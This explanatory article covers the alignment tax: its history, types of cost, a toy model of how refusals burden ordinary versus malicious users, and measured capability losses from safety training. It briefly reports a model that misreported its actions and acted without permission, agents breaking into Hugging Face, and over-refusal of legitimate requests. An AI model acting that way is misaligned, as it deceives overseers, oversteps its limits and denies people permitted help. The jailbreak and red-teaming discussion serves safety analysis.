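# The alignment tax, and whether safety training costs malicious users more than ordinary ones

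## What is the alignment tax?

The alignment tax is any ability lost, and any extra money and time spent, in building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want of it without harming others. The term comes from AI safety research of the late 2010s, when researchers worried that developers in a hurry would skip alignment to avoid the tax.

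Misuse complicates measuring the tax, because making a model less useful is a loss when the user is an accountant but is what the developer wants when the user is planning a fraud. Early writing on the tax was about other questions, not whether the same safety training can reduce a model's usefulness more for the fraudster than for the accountant. Answering that takes some background on how developers build language models and how they let people use them.

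### How developers train and release models

The first stage in building a large language model is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The result, called a base model, is awkward to use. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

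Instruction training deals with much of that. People write sample requests with good answers, and the developer trains the model further on these pairs. Preference training usually follows, most often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

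Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful. It can use the same methods, with demonstrations and comparisons that favour declining. It changes how the model responds but leaves much of the knowledge from pretraining in the network, so jailbreaks are still possible. These are inputs that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Many developers therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. A jailbreak that works on the model still has to get past the classifier.

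Which of these protections stay in place depends on how people access the model. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or another provider, which can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers the network learned in training), run the model privately and modify it. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training but not the provider's classifiers and monitoring, and users can train it again.

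A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, and laboratories usually keep such models in-house for testing. An unrestricted model is one that somebody has released without refusals or altered to remove them. Sellers and hobbyists often advertise these as "uncensored".

### Where the term comes from

The idea predates today's chatbots. In an essay dated 22 February 2017 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one careful and the other taking every shortcut. He argued that the careful one would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. He drew analogies with engineering, where a space probe needs far more checking before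 launch because nobody can repair it afterward, and rockets would be much cheaper if it did not matter whether they exploded. His argument covered only development time, and it concerned systems well beyond any that existed in 2017.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, then brought the phrase into use. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, its first recorded use was in Christiano's talk "Current work in AI alignment", given at a conference in San Francisco in August 2019 and published in April 2020, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano wanted an AI that is competent and robustly tries to do what its owner wants. When those two goals conflict, the tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

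A slide from the talk, which Christiano (2019) posted in *AI alignment landscape*, narrows the meaning further. According to a comment there by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, the slide divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world, and applies the tax only to alignment. Under that scheme, a model that tries to help but gets the answer wrong has a competence problem, and the work of fixing it isn't part of the alignment tax.

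According to the entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment has taken place, the word "tax" can mislead because the cost includes developers' time, computing and lost performance as well as money. The entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a total tax ("Max Tax"), alignment removes all of the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. Reality probably falls somewhere in between, according to the entry. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) disputes that no tax is the best possible case, because alignment work might make systems more capable, and developers would then want it for selfish reasons.

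Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, this can be achieved by persuading individual developers to pay or by coordinating a group of them to pay together. Reducing the tax means either advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align ahead of the rest or making existing algorithms easier to align. Reducing the tax also makes it easier to persuade developers to pay what remains.

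*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax on Anthropic models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. It compared each model's abilities with and without a prompt containing about 4,600 words of invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. With the prompt, small models generally did worse at language and coding tasks, while large ones performed at about the same level. A prompt is about the lightest form of alignment, so little follows from this about heavier safety training.

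People often use "safety tax" to mean the whole alignment tax, but the term is more useful when it means only the loss of task performance after safety training.

### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post published no later than January 2023.

A performance tax is the drop in ability when the aligned version of a model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned version. OpenAI found one in the first version of InstructGPT, its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. Scores fell on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and mixing pretraining text back into the later training recovered most of the loss.

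Leike preferred a measure that converts more directly into money. It is the extra computing the aligned model needs, while answering, to raise its performance from Z′ back to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. For a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike calculates a tax of 40%, although counting only the three additional attempts, as the first example does, gives 30%. The measure assumes that more computing can restore the lost performance, which is plausible for a slightly weaker translator but much less so for a model that declines the same question every time.

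Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning a model: researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who supply feedback. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that for InstructGPT these came to between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of this did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort. The tax could therefore shrink as a share of the budget as models grow, though Leike thought that in practice developers put bigger teams onto their more expensive models.

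The third tax is time to deployment, the calendar time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. The training steps run largely in sequence, and each tends to need debugging and repetition. The whole process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the post it took about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to carry over to much more capable models, because people would struggle to judge those models' work and would therefore need new methods to train them.

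OpenAI provided a large example on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October inside ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The model had fallen short of the company's safety standard, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gave details from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing hard tasks without human help, but in alignment tests it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

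The case fits Leike's third category slightly imperfectly, because OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra instead of delaying it until it was ready. The company turned to making later models safer, so customers had to wait for a successor, and part of the development money produced nothing they could use. Earlier in the year, safety concerns had delayed OpenAI's work more directly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to tighten its controls. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

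A method can do well on one part of the alignment tax and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date. It rates one family of methods, training state-of-the-art systems to have human values, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get working, a delay that a benchmark score would not show.

### Why a small tax might matter

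Leike imagines several companies with roughly equal pretrained models. If one aligns its model more thoroughly and loses some performance on a capability that certain customers care about, those customers have a reason to move to a competitor that did less. Businesses that use a model over the internet can switch suppliers easily and cheaply. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, since being 10% more expensive than the competition could lose a company many customers over the years. In a passage that Wiktionary quotes, the InstructGPT researchers likewise wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people an incentive to use models that are "unaligned but more capable".

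A company would face the pressure even without competitors. Buyers value a weaker product less, and each day of delay loses the company sales if customers would have paid for the unaligned version.

Leike's real-world example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and gained more users. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways. The example is weak evidence for a general law.

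Release dates can differ for the same reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August 2026, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a pause expensive. OpenAI's decision to pause anyway counts against any strong claim that competition prevents companies from accepting the tax, but it does not show how long a company could keep accepting it while its rivals did not.

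The main reply to the market argument is that alignment can be a selling point. Base models are hard to steer, and most customers would gladly give up a few benchmark points for a model that does as they ask. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Human evaluators on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Since GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger, this preference suggests that the tax on this kind of alignment was well below zero for most uses. An agent that misreports its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, would presumably be hard to sell for the same reason.

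The reply is good but has two limits. First, customers reward the alignment they notice and benefit from, which may be less than everyone else needs. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain by deploying it but not safe enough for society to gain. Alignment work that moves a system into the valley leaves the world worse off than if the system had stayed too unsafe to be worth deploying. Second, as Leike pointed out, the comparison with GPT-3 did not account for content restrictions, and a model that refuses legitimate requests may have an additional performance tax.

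The tax also hardly matters for some uses. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research and so have no customers to lose. If this research would cost 1% of a new system's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11%. Delay would still be a problem, because alignment research has to keep up with the systems it is meant for.

### Doing what is intended, and refusing

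Leike's caveat about content restrictions shows that the term "alignment tax" covers two different taxes. One comes from making a system do what is intended, which means following instructions, staying within the task and reporting truthfully on what it did, and the other comes from making it refuse requests.

Much of the confusion comes from definitions of alignment that include both helping the user and refusing harmful requests. Askell and colleagues call an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and they count politely refusing to aid in a dangerous act, such as building a bomb, as part of being harmless. They acknowledge that helping someone who asks for something harmful conflicts with being harmless to others. Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that robustly tries to do what its owner wants. That definition doesn't have this conflict built in, and it doesn't include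 refusals unless the owner wants them.

A helpful-only model may follow instructions superbly yet never refuse a request, and in the wrong hands its skill at following instructions makes it more dangerous. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* lists a "bad principal problem" among the ways alignment can go wrong, which concerns whom the AI system is aligned with. Conversely, a model could have the faults that OpenAI described in GPT-6.1 Astra, dishonesty and overstepping, and still refuse every request for a weapon.

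Evidence about one kind of alignment tax is therefore weak evidence about the other. People's preference for InstructGPT is evidence that the benefits of training a model to follow instructions outweigh the drawbacks, but not that the same is true of training it to refuse. The DALL·E 2 comparison does concern restrictions, and it weakly suggests that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

The two burdens also fall on different people. In Christiano's sentence, the "I" who bears the burden also insists on alignment and gets a trustworthy system in return. A refusal burdens the person who asked, while any benefit goes to somebody who might otherwise have come to harm. The developer wants that burden to fall on a poisoner who asks about a lethal dose, but when a nurse asks the same question, the hospital loses something and nobody is safer.

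The nurse and the poisoner may word their requests identically, so a developer that wants to treat them differently has to know something about them beyond the question. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, which it trained to allow adjustments for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Without such information, refusal training affects both people equally when they ask, and how much it ultimately hinders each of them depends on where else they can get the answer.

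## What would it mean for safety training to cost malicious users more than ordinary ones?

Safety training burdens malicious users more than ordinary ones if it removes a larger share of the value the model would otherwise have for them. Each user's loss depends on several separate factors, and writing them as symbols makes it easier to see which ones matter.

### What each user keeps

Take a hosted model that would be worth V to either kind of user if it had no safety training. The unit could be money or hours of work saved. After safety training, an ordinary user keeps

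V(1 − t)(1 − f)

and a malicious user of the same model keeps

V · s · (1 − j) − c.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the model without safety training | 100 |
| t | Performance loss from safety training | 0.02 |
| f | Over-refusal rate: the share of legitimate requests that the model declines | 0.005 |
| s | Share of malicious requests that the model eventually answers | 0.5 |
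| j | Jailbreak tax: the share of its original accuracy that the model loses when it answers under a jailbreak | 0.3 |
| c | Cost to the attacker of effort and the risk of exposure | 5 |

The formulas are a simplification made for this text, and the numbers are only illustrative. With these numbers, the ordinary user keeps about 97.5, a loss of 2.5, and the attacker keeps 30, a loss of 70. Refusals account for 50 of the attacker's loss, worse answers for 15, and effort and exposure for 5. The attacker's formula leaves out t because j is meant to cover any loss of quality in the attacker's answers.

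The ordinary user can also lose more than the attacker. Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak that always works (s = 1), doesn't make the answers worse (j = 0) and takes almost no effort (c = 1). The attacker then keeps 99, while the ordinary user, who still has a slightly weaker model and gets the occasional refusal, keeps 97.5.

Subtracting c as a lump sum is crude, because effort matters mostly when it makes people give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models when novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) would give up. A red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then adds time for account bans and combines the result with experts' estimates of how long a novice would keep trying.

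If a novice would need 10 days to work through 100 requests on an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 30 that they would otherwise have had on day 10. Anyone who would have quit after three weeks never gets that far. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if it had not deployed the model. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it improves on a fixed c.

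### The attacker's alternative

The attacker in the example keeps 30 only if nothing better is available elsewhere. The alternative might be an unrestricted model, a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable accomplice. If A is the value of that alternative, minus the money and effort needed to use it, an attacker who knows about both options gets the larger of A and the hosted model's value.

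If an unrestricted model is worth 20 to the attacker, the hosted model remains the better choice, and stricter refusals can still reduce what the attacker gets, though not below 20. If the unrestricted model is worth 55, the attacker switches to it, and stricter refusals no longer reduce what the attacker gets. Safeguards can therefore reduce what this attacker gets by at most V − A, which is 80 when the unrestricted model is worth 20 and 45 when it is worth 55.

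If the attacker has an alternative worth 55, the developer is also stricter than it needs to be against this attacker. The hosted model would be worth 55 to the attacker only if it eventually answered about 86% of malicious requests instead of 50%. Below that share, the attacker uses the alternative, while ordinary users still lose value to the strictness. If the developer tightens refusals further and f rises from 0.005 to 0.02, the ordinary user's value falls from 97.5 to 96, and the attacker still gets 55. How close real unrestricted models come to the best hosted ones is an empirical question.

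Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies similar logic to whether a developer should release a model's weights, and adds time to the argument. Withholding a model delays only people who lack another route to a comparable one. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the share still without one after T years is e^(−λT). The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. At those rates, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute after one year, so withholding the model would delay a larger share of defenders than of adversaries.

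These rates are assumptions. If defenders find substitutes faster, or if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, release adds more to what the adversaries can do than to what the defenders can do.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to open-weight models, asking how much they add to the risk society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. The same subtraction works for a hosted model. In the example, the model adds 10 for the attacker when the alternative is worth 20, and nothing when the alternative is worth 55.

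The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show an increase in risk by themselves, though this doesn't make them wrong.

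They also did two trial analyses of their own, with different results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for non-consensual sexual images of real people, because people could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use the adapted models far more easily than Photoshop. They made the judgement about vulnerabilities in February 2024, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

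The framework supports taking the attacker's alternative into account, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that it offers no way to weigh benefits against risk. If a model adds 10 to what an attacker can get, the framework doesn't show how much legitimate use is worth giving up to remove that 10.

A lot also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, contrasts a baseline without modern AI systems (for example, only the technology of 2023) with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which they used. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicated some comparison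 with competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

If competitors' models are the baseline, risk can build up in small steps. When each new model is worth 5 more to an attacker than the best one before it, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the attacker is 50 better off. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against it especially for open-weight models, because nobody can effectively withdraw them after release. A fixed historical baseline avoids the problem, but the *Technical Report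 on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cautions that such a baseline could handicap development, depending on what other actors do.

So the ceiling of V − A is right for one developer that takes everyone else's models as given, but misleading for developers as a group, because their own releases raise A. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to.

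### Why most refusals can hit legitimate requests

Comparing one ordinary user with one attacker ignores how rare attackers are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that it refuses 95% of the malicious ones and 0.5% of the rest. It then refuses 950 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. So 84% of its refusals are of legitimate requests, even though it is 190 times as likely to refuse a malicious request.

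Both statements are true because they start from different groups. The 84% is calculated from the refusals and is the chance that a refused user had a legitimate purpose. It matters when deciding whether to treat a refusal as evidence of bad intent, for example by closing the user's account. The 190 is calculated from the requests and compares how often the model refuses malicious and legitimate ones, so it shows whether safety training burdens malicious requests more.

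Of these figures, only the 84% depends on how common misuse is. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, the same safeguards would correctly refuse 9,500 of them and mistakenly refuse 4,950 legitimate requests, so legitimate requests would make up 34% of refusals. The safeguards would still refuse malicious requests at 190 times the rate of legitimate ones, and an ordinary user would still be refused about once in every 200 requests.

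A model can refuse 95% of attempts and still eventually answer half of an attacker's requests, as assumed earlier. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried a request 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and each one takes time and gives the provider another opportunity to notice the attacker, both of which are part of c.

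Computer security researchers have long studied this arithmetic. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on the "base-rate fallacy", the mistake of looking at a low false-alarm rate and forgetting how rare real attacks are. *PhreshPhish* (2025) measured the effect with four models that detect phishing websites. When 24% of the sites were phishing, most of the models scored above 95% on average precision, which roughly reflects how often a flagged site was really phishing. All four scored lower as the share of phishing sites fell towards 0.05%, the level in the hardest test.

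*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious computer commands, recommends tolerating more false alarms and having human analysts sort through them, rather than missing attacks. That advice doesn't transfer well to refusals, because usually no analyst reads a nurse's legitimate request before the model refuses it.

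Counting refusals also treats every request as equally important. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, weigh them instead, using what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their equation multiplies four ratios:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (effect on misuses ÷ effect on uses)

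The product is, in effect, the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. Above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside what it costs to build. In the example there are 1,000 misuses and 999,000 legitimate uses, and the true-positive rate is 190 times the false-positive rate. If refusing a request completely prevents the use or misuse, the refusals break even when one misuse does about 5.3 times as much harm as one legitimate use is worth. Serious fraud would easily exceed that threshold, but a mildly insulting poem might not.

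A refusal's effect on attackers depends on whether they get the same help elsewhere. If nine out of ten refused attackers do, and ordinary users go without, the break-even point rises from 5.3 to about 53.

### Different attackers and different harms

A single set of values for "the attacker" hides differences between attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, using a scale of attackers that runs from amateurs to top state operations. The AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. It did not consistently help less capable attackers more than capable ones, or the reverse. The increases came variously from more attackers, more attempts, a better chance of success and greater damage. The estimates rest on the judgement of experts and of language models simulating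 experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Suppose that 90 of 100 attackers are opportunists whose best alternative is worth 5, and the other 10 are skilled attackers whose best alternative is worth 55. If stricter refusals reduce the value of the hosted model from 30 to 10, each opportunist loses 20, while the skilled attackers lose nothing because their alternative was already better. Whether the stricter refusals are a success depends on which group does the damage.

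Commey's model similarly distinguishes opportunists from sophisticated users. Opportunists have few substitutes, so safeguards can deter them even when a sophisticated user could remove those safeguards. In the illustrative baseline, the default safeguards on an open-weight model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defenders' work by 13%. They are worth having if the misuse they prevent outweighs the lost defensive work and any other lost benefits. Commey concludes that controlling access is harder to justify when a state already has an equivalent model. It leaves the state's ability unchanged and deprives defenders of a tool, so only the other misuse and the irreversible losses it prevents can justify it.

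The assumption that attackers move to the best alternative is also doubtful. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for it to hold. Attackers must know about the riskier model, but they may instead use a better-known, less capable one. They must be able to switch easily, which is often true but less so when the alternative is an open-weight model they have to run themselves. Using both models together must give them no advantage over using the better one alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. For example, if an attacker values the hosted model alone at 30, the unrestricted model alone at 55 and the two together at 65, the hosted model still adds 10, so its safeguards still matter even if the attacker seems to have switched.

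The largest gap in the formulas is that they measure what the attacker gains, although safeguards exist to protect other people. A thief may gain very little from an attack that closes a hospital. Percentages can be just as misleading about harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill vastly more people. If one misuse could kill thousands of people, 4,995 mistaken refusals may be well worth accepting for a modest reduction in its probability, even though they outnumber the correct ones by five to one.

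The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. If a plan depends on ten independent answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, all ten will be right less than 3% of the time, so a jailbreak tax of 0.3 would hurt the plan far more than the formula implies. If one answer is enough, refusing half of the requests gives little protection. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to justify for threats in which a few requests can cause significant harm.

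## Does safety training make a model less capable?

The earlier example assumed that safety training reduces a model's performance by 2%. Researchers have measured effects ranging from a slight gain to the loss of more than two-thirds of a model's average accuracy on reasoning tests. Much of the difference comes from how developers do the training. A quick round of refusal training on a finished model can greatly reduce its performance, while safety training mixed in with the rest of the model's training usually does little harm. Any loss affects every answer ordinary users get, but it affects attackers only when the model answers their requests. A large loss would therefore weaken the case that safety training mainly burdens malicious users.

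### Early results

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives scores for InstructGPT. On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100 before RLHF and 43.7 after. Its score for translating French into English fell from 38.9 to 24.2, and its score on DROP, which tests reasoning about the contents of a paragraph, fell from 27.5 to 13.1.

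OpenAI recovered much of this by changing what the training rewarded. At each step of training, the computer works out a gradient, which is the direction in which to nudge every parameter to improve results on the current examples. Ordinary RLHF aims for a high score from the reward model, minus a penalty if the model drifts too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues added a term for how well the model still predicted pretraining text, so the training maximised

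reward − β × drift + γ × log-probability of pretraining text

Each training update now pushed the model towards predicting ordinary text as well as towards answers that people prefer. The SQuADv2 score rose back to 59.9 and the translation score to 34.3, and people liked the model's answers about as much as before. The DROP score barely recovered, reaching only 15.2.

Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 100 times its usual value left losses in place and significantly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' requests, so a model can stay close to its old behaviour there while its translation gets worse. The amount of pretraining text that OpenAI chose doubled the training time for this stage, but training the largest model this way still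 took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

The training had also partly changed how the model responded to questions without worked examples, rather than what it could do. When the prompt included examples, the model trained with pretraining text scored 69.9 on SQuADv2 and 33.3 on DROP, compared with 69.8 and 35.3 for GPT-3. Customers may not have noticed even the real losses, because only about 18% of their requests were for classification or question answering, which such benchmarks mostly test.

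OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 replied with similar questions, while InstructGPT gave advice. In this case, the training made the model more useful to malicious users as well as to ordinary ones.

Anthropic's experiments included refusals. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on two sets of human comparisons. For one set, people asked for help with everyday writing and questions, then picked the more helpful answer. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful one so that training could discourage it.

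After the training, the small models got worse on a range of benchmarks. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and did about as well as before on tests with them. The only exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Models that Anthropic had already trained on Python code also became better at programming.

Bai and colleagues call these gains "alignment bonuses". Since they appeared only when the prompt had no worked examples, the training probably taught the models to recognise what kind of answer was expected, which examples would have shown them anyway. The models would then be using existing ability better rather than gaining new ability, but a user who types a question without examples still benefits. The difference between small and large models matches what Askell and colleagues had found with a prompt alone. Bai and colleagues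 warned that anyone who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones, which are less prone to forgetting.

That warning applies to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which mainly studied OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The study used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a simple form of RLHF that repeatedly generates several answers and trains the model on the one that the reward model scores highest. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while those on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell too.

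Lin and colleagues tried several remedies, including stopping the training early and penalising changes to the parameters. These reduced the loss of ability but also the reward. The best of the simple methods was model averaging, which sets each parameter to a weighted average of its values before and after RLHF. It did better on two of three benchmarks than training on old pretraining text, even when they used four times as much of that text as RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01% of what the model had originally learned from. Averaging different layers in different proportions worked better still, but did not remove the loss completely.

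The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison for what was then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with rewards for refusing requests for harmful content, which InstructGPT's training did not include, and with rewards for answering harmless requests. The released GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did, so OpenAI made the model refuse many more of these requests without lowering its average exam score.

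GPT-4 did become less well calibrated, which an exam average doesn't measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer an 80% probability. On a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before this training and much less so afterward. Poor calibration makes it harder to know which answers need checking. The loss isn't inevitable, since *SuperHF* (2023) found that RLHF slightly improved calibration when it started from the base model LLaMA, though it worsened calibration when it started from a model already trained to follow instructions.

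### The safety tax on reasoning models

Losses were much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made it by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model, on worked solutions to problems. The team then trained it only on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, making five passes through the set.

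They compared two datasets for this training. In DirectRefusal, which they made, each response is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, a sample from an existing collection called SafeChain, has long reasoning before the final response. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked the model 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen and used another model to judge the answers.

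| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with direct refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

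Safety training with direct refusals removed nearly all of the model's harmful answers and almost half of its accuracy. After about ten minutes of this training on eight high-end chips, the model scored lower on all three tests than it had before its reasoning training. In the earlier formula, t would be 0.49 instead of 0.02. With reasoned refusals, t would be 0.11, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

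Direct refusals reduced accuracy more than reasoned ones, partly because they taught the model to refuse more. Even allowing for that, accuracy fell by about 0.52 points for each percentage point off the rate of harmful answers with direct refusals, compared with 0.24 with reasoned ones. This comparison assumes that the first harmful answers are as hard to remove as the last, which may not be true.

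Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, testing accuracy only on GPQA. Training on direct refusals lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both. Training on reasoned refusals lowered it by only 1 point in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In LIMO-32B it lowered accuracy by 8 points and did not improve safety, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

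The table also shows that reasoning training made the models less safe. It raised s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, although it was meant only to improve problem-solving. The rate rose in the other two models as well, to 50.7% and 29.5%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that leading reasoning models are often as vulnerable on safety as other models, or more so. Malicious users therefore have two reasons to prefer an unprotected reasoning model: it is more capable and it refuses less.

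The exact sizes warrant some caution. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% with reasoned refusals is a difference of three problems. The safety score also counts some fairly trivial answers as harmful. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question asks for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word".

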